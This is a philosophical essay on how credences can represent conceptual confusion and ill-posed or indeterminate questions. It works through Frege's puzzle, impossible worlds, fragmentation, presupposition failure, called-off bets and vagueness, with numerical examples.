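Lois Lane doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. She has credence 0.99 that Superman can fly and 0.01 that Clark can. Her confusion is separatory, because she takes one man to be two. If names refer to the same thing in every possible world, as Kripke held, then Superman can fly in exactly the worlds where Clark can. Lois then has two credences in one set of worlds, but a credence function can assign that set only one number.

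A bookmaker who knows that Clark is Superman can exploit Lois's credences. Lois will pay 98 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Superman can fly, and she will sell, for 2 cents, a ticket worth $1 if Clark can fly. Either both tickets pay or neither does, so she loses 96 cents whatever happens. Her credences are irrational by the standard of the Dutch book argument, even though she hasn't reasoned badly and only lacks a piece of information.

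If we use the diagonal proposition, her ignorance is partly about what the two names refer to. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, doubts that this fits many such cases. Tom may know that "George Orwell" refers to a famous author and that "Eric Blair" refers to a customer in the café, and still not know that they are the same man. He seems to understand both names fully. If so, we need contents finer than sets of possible worlds, so that two sentences true in exactly the same worlds can have different credences.

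### Frege's puzzle with numbers

Frege's puzzle is how "Clark is Superman" can be informative when "Clark is Clark" is not, although both are about one man being himself. Chalmers's *Probability and Propositions*, an early version of *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence*, restates the puzzle in terms of credences and updating.

In one of his examples, Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has a certain trait. One in ten people with this trait have schizophrenia, but nine in ten of those who also have a second trait do. Utterson's credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is therefore 0.1, and it would rise to 0.9 if he learned that Jekyll had the second trait. He then meets Mr Hyde and sees that Hyde has the second trait. Jekyll is Hyde, but Utterson has no reason to suspect this. If "Jekyll has the second trait" and "Hyde has the second trait" are the same proposition, Utterson has just learned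 it, and conditionalization raises his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia to 0.9, which is plainly wrong.

Another example shows why it is useful to give identities credences between 0 and 1. In the 1980s somebody wrote comic letters to Californian newspapers under the name Wanda Tinasky. Suppose that Don Foster, the scholar who later investigated, thought the author was equally likely to be the novelist Thomas Pynchon or a poet called Tom Hawkins. He then found similarities to Hawkins's writing that were 99 times as probable if Hawkins was the author as if Pynchon was. His credence in Hawkins should rise from 0.5 to 0.99. But if "Tinasky is Hawkins" has the same content as "Tinasky is Tinasky", he should have been certain of it before he read any of the letters.

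Chalmers rejects the possible reply that an ideal reasoner knows every true identity, just as she knows every theorem, because this asks far too much of her. Suppose we use "Tau" to name the truth value of "it is raining in Lima". If it is raining there, "Tau is the value true" is a true identity, so she would have to know it. The same goes for any other sentence, so she would know everything and have no use for credences.

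### Sentences, guises and centred worlds

The simplest remedy is to assign credences to sentences. Lois can then give "Superman can fly" 0.99 and "Clark can fly" 0.01. But people can be uncertain about an identity without putting it into words. Chalmers describes a man in a hall of mirrors who sees hundreds of reflections but knows that the hall contains only three red balls. He has no names for the balls, but he wonders whether a reflection on his left and one on his right show the same ball, and gives this a credence of about one third.

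If we assign credence to sentences, we also lose the structure of sets of worlds, which explained why nobody should be more confident of "A and B" than of A. If we drop the axioms as well, we don't know how to calculate an expected utility. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine someone who has to press a piano key with her left hand and could use her ring finger. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same action, but they are different sentences, and nothing guarantees that they have the same expected utility.

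We could instead say that Lois has different credences in the same proposition under different guises, or ways of thinking about the man. But if each guise has its own credence function, Bayesian theory has no rule for how evidence she gets about him under one guise should affect her credences under another. Chalmers thinks it would work better to assign credences to pairs of a guise and a proposition, though this amounts to accepting finer contents.

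Chalmers uses centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked as what "I" and "now" refer to. Suppose Lois accepted a complete description of such a world, written without names like "Superman", as true of her own situation. The centred worlds whose descriptions would make her certain that Clark can fly form what Chalmers calls the primary intension of "Clark can fly". In some of these worlds, the reporter at the next desk and the man in the cape are different people, so "Superman can fly" has a different primary intension.

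Lois's credences might then look like this:

| Kind of world | Credence |
| --- | --- |
| One man is both, and he can fly | 0.009 |
| One man is both, and he can't fly | 0.001 |
| Two men, and only the one in the cape can fly | 0.980 |
| Two men, and both can fly | 0.001 |
| Two men, and neither can fly | 0.009 |

Her credence that Superman can fly is 0.009 + 0.980 + 0.001 = 0.99, and her credence that Clark can is 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01. If she sees Clark change into the cape and concludes that he and Superman are one man, conditionalization leaves only the first two rows, and her credence that Clark can fly rises to 0.9. The model represents her confusion as a credence of 0.99 in worlds with two men, predicts her bets, and describes how she stops being confused.

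This approach has drawbacks too. The definition relies on a large idealization, because nobody could take in a complete description of a world. Chalmers also has to assume that there are enough centred worlds to cover everything a rational person can doubt. If an omniscient being exists in every possible world, the model has no world to which somebody could assign their 0.5 credence that there is no such being. Chalmers believes that there are no necessities of this kind, and would add further scenarios to the model if there were. A critic could also object that the entries in a credence function belong to a model, and that we can't infer from them what beliefs are really about. That may be right, but the model still needs separate entries for Superman and Clark.

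### Descriptions and expected utility

The problem also arises for people who aren't confused. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, argues that credence reports are "opaque", meaning that their truth can depend on which words we use to pick out the people and things they are about. Scientists and economists often use credences without taking this into account. Mahtani argues that the actions, states and outcomes in a decision table are all sensitive to description, and applies the point to the two-envelope paradox.

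In a simple version, you hold one of two envelopes and may swap it for the other. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, but you have no idea which one you hold.

| Description of the amounts | Expected value of keeping | Expected value of swapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x is the amount in your envelope | x | ½ × 2x + ½ × ½x = 1.25x |
| s is the smaller of the two amounts | ½ × s + ½ × 2s = 1.5s | ½ × 2s + ½ × s = 1.5s |

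The first row makes swapping look better, which is absurd because the same argument would then favour swapping back. The problem arises because "the amount in your envelope" refers to the smaller amount in one state and the larger in the other. Mahtani concludes that we need a general restriction on which decision tables are acceptable.

The same thing happens when a decision affects several people. According to the ex ante Pareto principle, we should prefer a policy if it gives everyone prospects at least as good and gives somebody better ones. In *The ex ante pareto principle*, Mahtani (2017) argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we designate that person. Suppose a fair coin has already picked Ann or Bob as the winner of a draw, but we don't know which. One policy gives the winner 10 units of welfare and the loser none, and another gives each of them 4. Ann and Bob each expect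 5 from the first policy, so it seems better for both. But if we call them "the winner" and "the loser", it is worse for the loser. Mahtani revises the principle by drawing on supervaluationism, which looks for verdicts that hold on every acceptable reading, and accepts that the revised principle settles fewer cases.

Someone choosing between these policies needn't be confused about anything. She knows that the winner is either Ann or Bob, and the only thing she doesn't know is the result of the toss. Credences in general are therefore sensitive to how things are described, so finding this sensitivity in someone's credences doesn't show that she has a defective concept.

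### Worlds that could not have been actual

Another remedy keeps propositions as sets of worlds but adds impossible worlds. In 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed including worlds that "look possible" to someone but break the laws of logic. For Lois, we need only a world where Clark isn't Superman, which is impossible if identities are necessary but breaks no law of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives the similar example of a world where da Vinci didn't paint the Mona Lisa, supposing that only he could have. With such worlds, we can read the "two men" rows of Lois's table literally, without replacing her names with descriptions.

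Logical ignorance is much harder to represent this way. If any set of sentences can be a world, the model allows someone to be certain that it is sunny and windy but have credence 0 that it is sunny. A better model would include only impossibilities that take some work to detect, so that it could describe someone who is competent at logic but doesn't know every theorem. Bjerring proves in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that this can't be done with complete worlds, which contain, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation.

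Suppose a world contains these four sentences:

1. It is Sunday.
2. It is raining.
3. If it is Sunday, then if it is raining, the museum is full.
4. The museum is not full.

Reaching a contradiction takes two steps, so the impossibility is subtle by Bjerring's definition. But a complete world must also contain either "if it is raining, the museum is full" or its negation, and either one makes the impossibility blatant. If the world contains the conditional, then the conditional and sentence 2 together imply, in one step, a conclusion that contradicts sentence 4. If it contains the negation, then sentences 1 and 3 imply the conditional in one step, which contradicts the negation.

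Bjerring proves that the same thing happens with every logically impossible complete world. If a world obeyed the simple rules for "not" and "if" everywhere, we could make all its sentences true together by treating the basic sentences it contains as true and all other basic sentences as false, so the world would be possible. An impossible world must therefore break one of these rules, and a competent reasoner can spot the violation in a single step. If we exclude blatantly impossible worlds, only possible worlds remain, and the agent is logically omniscient again.

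Bjerring suggests the most promising way out is to allow partial worlds, which leave some sentences undecided. The world above could leave unsettled whether the museum is full if it is raining. But worlds that are too partial omit even obvious logical truths, and Bjerring leaves open how partial they should be. Mahtani raises a related worry about a proposal by Christian List, who builds worlds from sets of sentences that the agent can't currently show to be inconsistent. An agent may be unable to show that the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent with the negation of a hard theorem, yet be able to show that any complete world containing them all is inconsistent.

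Schwarz raises a more basic objection in *Logical omniscience*. He describes making a chess move without noticing that it lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. It is hard to say which impossible situation he believed in, since he knew how every piece could move. He had all the information but hadn't put it together. Someone in this position isn't conceptually confused either, because he has good concepts of a bishop and of checkmate.

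### Several credence functions in one head

Elga and Rayo base their theory of credence and decision on fragmentation, which Lewis used to explain his inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street. They imagine two people who need a six-letter word ending in MT for a crossword. Both can spell "dreamt", but only one of them thinks of it. They model the one who is stuck with an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with its own credence function. Her credence that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling might be 0.99 when the word comes up in conversation and 0.05 when she is looking at the blanks. Each function obeys the probability axioms, and she maximizes expected utility using the one for her situation.

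Elga and Rayo use several credence functions because a single one has a problem like Bjerring's. If a person's credence never falls when she takes an obvious logical step, it can't fall over a long proof made of such steps, so she must be at least as confident of the theorem as of the axioms. With several functions, each needs to fit only the obvious connections among the sentences she has in mind at the time.

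The theory also describes how thinking helps. Somebody offers Watson a £5 ticket that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first he might give the sentence a credence of 0.1, which makes the ticket worth £10 to him. The first bracket is true exactly when it is sunny, the last exactly when it is windy, and the middle one exactly when it is not both. Then, as he attends to each part, he conditionalizes all his credence functions on how that part works, until his credence in the sentence is 0. Elga and Rayo also treat the choice of what to think about next as a decision with an expected utility.

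Elga and Rayo apply the theory to a real case of a defective concept. Frege's axioms for the "extension" of a concept, roughly the collection of things it applies to, were contradictory, as Bertrand Russell told him in a letter in 1902. On their account, Frege could access every piece of the contradiction in one situation or another, but no single credence function contained them all. This is plausible because he could have found the contradiction by thinking. The account may also fit Aristotle, who already accepted the facts about falling bodies that caused problems for his concept of speed.

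It suits the children who conflated weight and density less well. We could give a child one credence function for blocks she sees alone and another for blocks she sees in pairs. But many children went by weight for some blocks and by density for others within a single sorting task. To match this, we would need a separate row for almost every block, and the table would list her answers without explaining them. Elga and Rayo recognize this danger and want the situations broad enough for a reasonably systematic description.

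Schwarz thinks fragmentation is more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude. A chess player can usually combine two or three relevant facts and fails only with seven or eight. The fragmentation models he knows of don't explain this. They also represent a failure to connect information a person already has. If Lois has learned that Clark is Superman but still panics when a gunman threatens him at the office, her beliefs are fragmented. Before she learned it, none of her fragments contained that fact, and she needed new evidence.

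### Beliefs as answers to questions

Stalnaker asks whether William III, who believed in 1700 that England could avoid war with France, also believed that it could avoid nuclear war with France. Every world without a war is a world without a nuclear war, so the standard model implies that he did. Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek avoid this result by making belief depend on a question. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer, and a person believes something only as an answer to a question she has. William had the question of whether there would be a war, but not the question of whether it would be nuclear.

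In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that this approach avoids some problems of logical omniscience but faces closely related ones. For example, an answer to how many ants are in a colony also settles whether that number is prime. If believing an answer to a detailed question means believing the answers to all the broader questions it settles, someone who believes there are 7,387 ants already believes that the number isn't prime, even if she has never worked out that it is 83 × 89. In *Idle Questions* (2024), Kipper and colleagues add that Hoek's version, in which a person's beliefs form a web of questions and answers, links belief to action too rigidly.

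Missing questions are relevant to confusion, but a person can lack a question without being confused. A list of the Florentine experimenters' questions would leave out Joseph Black's question of how much heat it takes to melt snow. So would a list for someone who has never thought about melting snow, though she may have perfectly clear ideas of heat and temperature.

Fred does have a question, whether Charley has eaten today, but it is a strange one. The table compares it with two questions his sister could ask.

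| What happened | Has at least one big ant eaten? | Have both eaten? | Has Charley eaten? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both ants ate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only Ant A ate | Yes | No | No clear answer |
| Only Ant B ate | Yes | No | No clear answer |
| Neither ate | No | No | No |

The questions Fred's sister asks don't capture every difference between worlds, but each puts every world in one of two groups. Fred's question doesn't, so we can't represent it as a coarser version of a good question. A theory that identifies questions with ways of dividing up the worlds therefore can't represent it, unless we use only worlds with a single big ant.

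### Why finer contents don't help Fred

Lois draws a distinction that possible worlds leave out, so we can represent her by adding finer contents. Fred fails to draw a distinction that possible worlds already make, between Ant A having eaten and Ant B having eaten. Assigning credences to sentences doesn't help, because he has only sentences about Charley. We could instead assign credences to pairs of a guise and a proposition, pairing his single guise with a proposition about Ant A and with another about Ant B. But he can't tell the two pairs apart, so we gain nothing by giving them separate credences.

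Fragmentation doesn't help either, because Fred combines too many of his beliefs, whereas Lewis combines too few. One could divide Fred's beliefs into those he got from Ant A and those he got from Ant B, but he uses both sets together whenever he thinks about Charley.

The standard model must assign credence 0 to "Ant A is Ant B", although Fred believes it according to the belief account of confusion. If we add impossible worlds in which the two ants are one, we can assign those worlds nearly all of his credence. In each of them, Ant A is healthy exactly when Ant B is, so conditionalization produces the right credences for Fred as he watches the ants being turned on their backs.

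Worlds with one big ant called Charley gave the same credences without anything impossible in them. The impossible worlds differ only in containing two names for the ant, which we supplied. With those names we can state in our own language what Fred has got wrong, which we couldn't do with the one-ant worlds. But they don't give Fred a thought of Ant A separate from his thought of Ant B, so he still can't ask himself whether the two are the same.

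## What credence should an ill-posed question get?

Fred's question, whether Charley has eaten, has no clear answer if only one of his two ants ate. Some questions have no correct answer even though everybody can tell apart the things they are about. Suppose two beacons in space are 300,000 kilometres apart, so that light takes one second to travel between them. Each beacon flashes once, and somebody asks whether the two flashes happened at the same time. Most people would assume the answer is yes or no, even if nobody knows which.

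Einstein showed in 1905 that the answer depends on the frame of reference, which assigns positions and times to events from a particular observer's viewpoint. No frame is more correct than the others. Suppose the flashes are simultaneous for someone at rest relative to the beacons. For the crew of a ship flying from one beacon towards the other at speed v, the time between the flashes is vL / (c²√(1 − v²/c²)), where L is the distance between the beacons and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, this is 0.75 seconds. A crew flying the other way at the same speed also measures 0.75 seconds, but with the flashes in the opposite order.

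"Did the flashes happen at the same time?" is a good question if the speaker has a frame of reference in mind. Without one, the question is ill-posed, meaning it has no correct answer because it presupposes something false or makes no sense.

### Three kinds of failure

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains. "Have you stopped smoking?" presupposes that the person used to smoke. Someone who never smoked can't correctly answer yes or no, and has to reject the question instead. In an example from Falbo's *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Gertrude wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking. She considers his health and his wife's dislike of the smell, but Russell never quit.

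"What colour is justice?" is a category mistake. Each word has a meaning, but justice isn't the kind of thing that has a colour. Other questions are nonsense because some of their words mean nothing. In *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, Willard-Kyle asks why the slithy toves gyred and gimbled in the wabe, using words Lewis Carroll made up.

A person may also fail to understand a well-posed question. A visitor to a physics laboratory might overhear "Is the ground state degenerate?" and repeat it without knowing what it means. The physicists understand the question and can find the answer. By trusting them, the visitor can even have a credence that the ground state is degenerate. We can describe him without a new kind of credence, although he still needs someone to explain the words.

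People can understand a question without understanding all its possible answers. Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, gives the example of asking what the Earth's core is made of. Someone who has never heard of sulfur can understand this question, even though sulfur is one possible answer. She has no credence in that answer, but her question is still well-posed.

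The question about the flashes is harder to classify. *In what ways can we can fail to answer a question?* groups "Did these things happen at the same absolute time?" with questions about the colour of justice. But the question would have an answer in possible worlds with an absolute time, and Newton thought ours was one of them. It therefore seems closer to asking a lifelong non-smoker whether he has stopped smoking, because it presupposes something that could have been true but isn't.

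### Zero, no credence, or a called-off bet

A doctor wonders whether a new patient has stopped smoking. Her credences are 0.3 that he used to smoke and has stopped, 0.1 that he still smokes, and 0.6 that he never smoked.

If she learns that he never smoked, she can give credence 0 to both "he has stopped" and "he still smokes". Credences in a proposition and its negation must sum to 1, but "he still smokes" is not the negation of "he has stopped". The negation is also true if he never smoked, so her credence in it is now 1. Her credences are coherent only because the algebra includes the possibility that he never smoked. If it contained just the two answers, giving both credence 0 would violate the probability axioms and leave her open to a Dutch book.

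The doctor could instead have no credence in either answer. This seems right for a question made of meaningless words, but it is a poor description of her before she learns the truth. She has opinions about the patient's smoking, and they affect what she does. Having no credence would also put her in the same position as somebody who has never thought about the patient.

De Finetti's treatment of conditional bets offers a third option. The doctor can ask how likely it is that the patient has stopped, given that he used to smoke, which is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. She should therefore be willing to pay 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he has stopped and nothing if he still smokes. If he never smoked, the bet is called off and she gets her 75 cents back. On average she gets back 0.3 × $1 + 0.6 × $0.75 = $0.75, so the price is fair.

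People do something similar in conversation when they ask, "If you used to smoke, have you stopped?" Willard-Kyle holds that we should inquire into a question only if we know it has a true answer, but exempts conditional questions like this one. Falbo thinks the exemption makes the rule look arbitrary, because conditional questions are a normal part of inquiry.

Called-off bets have two limitations. The credence of 0.75 doesn't indicate how likely the patient is to have smoked. A colleague who is 99% sure that he did could have the same conditional credence, and so could one who thinks it very unlikely. And if the doctor is certain that he never smoked, the formula requires dividing 0 by 0. Some theories allow conditional credences in such cases, but a bet can't reveal them if she is certain it will be called off, since she expects to lose nothing by accepting it at any price.

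### Questions with no true answer

If we treat a question as a way of dividing the possible worlds into cells, one for each answer, "Has he stopped smoking?" has two cells, and the worlds in which he never smoked are in neither. The doctor has a credence of 0.6 that the patient never smoked, so the simplest option is to add a third cell for those worlds.

The physicist Richard Cox made the same point in his logic of questions, which defines a question by the set of statements that answer it. Knuth's *What is a Question?* extends this work with the example "Who stole the tarts?" The possible answers are that Alice, the Knave of Hearts, the Mad Hatter or the White Rabbit did it. The question is "real" if one of these answers is true and "vain" if none is, as would be the case if nobody stole the tarts. Knuth points out that in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* it isn't clear that anybody stole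 them.

Suppose a detective asking who stole the tarts gives each of the four suspects a credence of 0.25. Her credences sum to 1, so she has assumed that the question is real. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody stole them, she should add this as a fifth possibility and reduce the others to 0.2 each. She is now asking who stole the tarts, if anyone did. *Towards the full information chain theory* (2012) states the general rule, in Cox's terms, that a question whose answers cover all the possibilities is always real.

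In *Questions, Relevance and Relative Entropy*, Caticha identifies a question with a probability distribution over its answers. This requires the answers to be exhaustive, so it excludes vain questions, which offer no true answer. His examples include whether a red book is green or blue, and whether the electron is a particle or a wave, to which he says the true answer is "neither".

But it is hard to be sure that a list of answers covers everything. Willard-Kyle considers the question of which of the Three Stooges, if any, were at the party. There are eight answers, one for each combination of Stooges, including none of them, and all eight assume there was a party. Adding "or something else" makes the list exhaustive, but it tells us very little about what to expect if none of the other answers is true.

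### Suspecting that a question is ill-posed

In the flashes example, suppose a physicist in 1904 believes in absolute time and has no reference frame in mind. He gives credence 0.7 to the flashes having happened at the same time and 0.3 to different times. A student today has heard that relativity makes such questions ill-posed but isn't convinced. She gives credence 0.4 to the question being ill-posed and divides the remaining 0.6 between the two answers in the same proportions as the physicist. After a good course on relativity, she is certain that the question is ill-posed.

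| | Same time | Different times | Ill-posed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicist in 1904 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Student before the course | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Student after the course | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can compare what they would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the flashes happened at the same time.

| | Fair price if an ill-posed question loses | Fair price if the bookmaker calls off the bet |
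| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicist in 1904 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Student before the course | $0.42 | $0.70 |
| Student after the course | $0 | Any price |

If the bookmaker calls off the bet when the question is ill-posed, the physicist and the sceptical student behave in the same way. A third cell can represent the difference between them and lets the student learn by conditionalization. Suppose the crew of a passing ship report that the flashes were 0.75 seconds apart, while observers at rest near the beacons report that they were simultaneous. She might expect this disagreement with probability 0.9 if the question is ill-posed, but only 0.05 if there is an absolute time, because somebody's clock would have to be faulty. Her credence that the question is ill-posed then rises from 0.4 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.03), or about 0.92.

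However, the third cell represents suspecting that one is confused, not being confused. The physicist is the most confused of the three, yet he gives the third cell no weight. We wrote 0 in the table, but the possibility may not even be in his algebra. He has the same credences as an engineer who has credence 0.7 that the flashes were simultaneous in the beacons' frame. The engineer is only uncertain, so the numbers don't show which of the two is confused.

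Some of the physicist's contemporaries were more suspicious. Henri Poincaré had argued in 1898 that we have no direct intuition of whether two distant events are simultaneous. We could represent a half-convinced reader by giving the third cell some weight. That reader would be less confused than the physicist but would seem less sure of herself.

A comment on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests modeling the feeling of confusion as credences that have become more spread out. This may describe the feeling, but here it would wrongly rank the student, before her course, as more confused than the physicist. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 1.50 bits for her and 0.88 bits for him. Her credences are more spread out because she has noticed a possible problem that he has missed.

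People can also suspect confusion where there is none. If a teacher wrongly tells a child that hotness is only a feeling, the child might have a credence of 0.5 that the question "Is the milk hotter than the water?" is ill-posed. The question is well-posed, since a thermometer could answer it.

People also need to agree on what belongs in the third cell before they bet on it. Suppose the flashes are three seconds apart in the beacons' frame. They are then at least 2.8 seconds apart in every other frame, so no observer would call them simultaneous. We could answer "no", because that is correct in every frame, or we could say the question is still ill-posed, because the speaker had no frame in mind.

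### Is nonsense false or meaningless?

So far the third cell has contained possible worlds, such as those in which the patient never smoked. It is harder to say what the cell should contain if a question is nonsense.

Rudolf Carnap thought that many traditional philosophical questions were pseudo-questions. In *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928), he imagines two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists. They agree on its position, shape and height, and disagree only about whether it is real in some further sense. Carnap holds that no observation could bear on this dispute and that neither geographer has made a factual claim. In a 1932 paper on eliminating metaphysics, he gives the example "Caesar is a prime number", which is grammatical but, in his view, neither true nor false.

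If Carnap is right, there is no proposition that Caesar is a prime number, and so nothing to have a credence in. We shouldn't give the sentence credence 0, because we would then have to give its negation credence 1, and the negation is meaningless too. We can still have credences about the words, which reflect ordinary uncertainty about English. For example, someone who hasn't read Lewis Carroll might have credence 0.3 that "toves" is the name of a real animal.

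Ofra Magidor argues in *Category Mistakes* (2013) that category mistakes are meaningful. One of her arguments is that we can use them to report what people think or say. "Tom dreamt that the number two is green" could be true, and it is hard to see how if "the number two is green" means nothing. Magidor explains the oddness of category mistakes as presupposition failure, because "The number two is green" presupposes that the number two has a colour. Category mistakes then belong with the question about smoking. If the sentence is simply false, we can give it credence 0 and its negation credence 1.

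This would make credences about category mistakes much easier to handle, and the argument from dream reports is strong. But the number two presumably has no colour in any possible world, so on the standard model everyone has credence 1 that it has no colour. The model therefore can't represent a child who wonders whether numbers have colours and has credence 0.1 that they do. Representing the child would require finer-grained contents or impossible worlds.

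Timothy Williamson doubts that philosophy has as many defective questions as Carnap thought. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he argues that the question of whether Mars was always either dry or not dry is about Mars, rather than about the word "dry" or our concept of dryness. More generally, he thinks that many philosophical questions are about the world, as other questions are, and that being hard to answer doesn't make them questions about words or concepts.

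The disagreement affects how much weight the third cell should get. Someone who agrees with Carnap might have a credence of 0.9 that the question whether we have free will is ill-posed, while someone who agrees with Williamson might have a credence of 0.1. Simultaneity gives each of them some support. The question about the flashes was ill-posed even though it seemed fine to almost everybody, so we should be humble about our own questions. But physicists discovered this by learning about space and time, not just by analysing the word "simultaneous".

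### Should we inquire into a question that may be ill-posed?

Somebody who hasn't settled a question may suspend judgement about it. Friedman argues that suspended judgement is an attitude to a question, although it is usually contrasted with believing or disbelieving a proposition. We say that Sam suspends judgement about whether grass is green, not that he "suspends judgement that grass is green". Friedman also distinguishes suspension from the "null state" of somebody who believes none of the answers and has no attitude to the question.

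Friedman holds that to suspend judgement is to have at least a mild interest in the answer. McGrath disagrees in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* In a passage that Friedman quotes, he imagines a woman who must decide whether an employee should lose their job. Better evidence will arrive next week, so she makes herself stop being curious to avoid deciding too early. McGrath thinks she is still suspending judgement. Friedman replies that if she really has lost all interest, she is back in the null state.

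This distinction is useful even if McGrath is right about curiosity. The physicist in 1904 can suspend judgement about whether the flashes were simultaneous, and would like to know. The student has no answer after her course either, but she isn't waiting for one. On Friedman's account, people need only understand a question to suspend judgement about it. If nobody can understand a nonsense question, nobody can suspend judgement about one, although people may think they are.

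It also seems wrong to call the physicist ignorant of whether the flashes happened at the same absolute time. According to *Ignorance, soundness, and norms of inquiry*, a person can be ignorant about a question only if it has a true answer, and this question has none. The physicist is ignorant of relativity, but his credence of 0.7 expresses uncertainty about a question he isn't ignorant about.

Willard-Kyle would say that someone who asks an ill-posed question shouldn't have inquired into it. In one of his examples, someone who remembers nothing about the sizes of the four inner planets asks whether Earth or Mars is the largest of them. This is an odd question because, if she has no reason to favour any planet, she should have a credence of 0.5 that the largest is Mercury or Venus. Her question does have a true answer, Earth, but she had no right to assume that it would.

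Falbo thinks Willard-Kyle's rule is too strict, because inquiry is often how people discover that a question is bad. She proposes that inquiry is permissible only if one can't rationally be sure that it won't improve one's understanding or knowledge of the matter. For example, if Gertrude has good but misleading evidence that Russell quit smoking, she may look for his reasons and find out that he never quit.

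An example from the history of physics supports Falbo. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure how fast the Earth moves through the ether, a substance that physicists thought carried light waves. The question had no true answer because there is no ether. Michelson and Morley did not know that it had a true answer, so the stricter rule would have forbidden a very useful experiment. If a credence function has a third cell, we can explain why the experiment was worth doing even for someone who doubted the ether, since the result could change how much weight she gave that cell.

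### Dissolving a question

Yudkowsky suggests in *Wrong Questions* that a question may be ill-posed if we can't even imagine a state of the world that would answer it. He contrasts "Why does anything exist at all?" with asking what Queen Elizabeth I thought when she woke up on her fortieth birthday. We may never learn what she thought, but we can easily imagine possible answers, so we are only ignorant of the answer.

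The cue isn't reliable. The physicist in 1904 could easily imagine two flashes going off at the same moment, but his question was still ill-posed. A commenter found the opposite problem with the question of whether wrong questions exist. He couldn't imagine a specific state of the world that would answer it, although Yudkowsky's advice depends on the answer being yes.

Yudkowsky also thinks it isn't enough to prove that a question is meaningless. *Dissolving the Question* considers whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. The tree makes vibrations in the air, and nobody has an experience of hearing. Someone may accept both facts and still feel that there is a further question. Yudkowsky suggests that the brain may have something like a central unit for "sound", connected to units for the particular features of sounds. Even after the facts have fixed all the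 other units, the central one can remain unsettled, and this feels like an unanswered question. To dissolve the question is to explain how the mind produces it, until that feeling goes away.

*Righting a Wrong Question* recommends replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The new question has an answer whether or not the old one does. For example, if I ask why I think I am wearing socks, I can trace the belief back through my eyes and the light to the socks. If I ask why I think there is a lake in the desert, I may find that hot air is bending the light and there is no lake.

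This fits well with credences, because an agent can assign them to rival explanations of her belief without assuming that her original question makes sense. For the flashes, one explanation is that people believe in absolute simultaneity because it exists. A better one is that, at ordinary speeds, the differences in timing between frames are almost always too small to notice. If two people 10 metres apart clap at the same moment, the claps are only about three millionths of a billionth of a second apart in the frame of a car passing at 30 metres per second. So we can use a single time for everything around us without any practical problems.

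But the physicist in 1904 couldn't have included this explanation among his hypotheses without the idea that simultaneity depends on the frame of reference. He would probably have said that he believed in absolute simultaneity because it was a fact. Similarly, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who tried to answer "Why do I think there is something instead of nothing?" could get no further than "Because I actually am experiencing something". Yudkowsky guarantees that such questions have answers, but admits that they may not be easy to find. Einstein made progress by asking how people could use light signals to set two distant clocks to the same time. He could then work out that observers in relative motion would get different results from this procedure.

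## What credence fits a question that has no determinate answer?

Jeff has some hair, but not much. His barber knows how many hairs he has and where each one grows, but still can't say whether Jeff is bald. Unlike the question about absolute simultaneity, this question presupposes nothing false, and it is easy to answer about most people. Jeff, however, is a borderline case. Many philosophers would say it is indeterminate whether he is bald, meaning that the sentence "Jeff is bald" makes sense but no fact settles whether it is true.

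Assigning a credence of 0.5 to the question about the barber, which may seem natural, would treat it like the question of whether a coin under a cup has landed heads. Lifting the cup would settle the coin question, but nothing similar would settle the one about the barber. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field (2000) also distinguishes borderline cases from facts that nobody could discover, such as some details of the inside of a black hole. He points out that Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify absolute simultaneity, but disagreed about whether there was any fact to verify.

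To compare the main proposals, suppose a guest meets Jeff, who is wearing a hat. She has credence 0.3 that he is clearly bald, 0.5 that he is a borderline case and 0.2 that he is clearly not bald. He then takes off the hat, and she learns everything the barber knows. Suppose Jeff is right in the middle of the borderline range.

| Proposal | "Bald" and "not bald", hat on | "Bald" and "not bald", hat off |
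| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary probability | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Separate vague partial belief | standard: 0.3 and 0.2; vague: 0.25 and 0.25 | standard: 0 and 0; vague: 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Credences that may sum to less than 1 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| Set of two credence functions | 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 |
| Expected degree of truth | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

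### Ordinary probability

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, although we can't know what it is. On this view, the guest's 0.5 expresses ordinary uncertainty about whether Jeff has at least that many hairs.

Williamson has a simple argument for such hidden facts. Either Jeff is bald or he isn't, and whichever is true is a fact, so there is a fact about whether he is bald. Field finds this epistemicist conclusion "beyond belief". He accepts that Jeff is either bald or not, but denies that "Jeff is bald" implies "it is a determinate fact that Jeff is bald".

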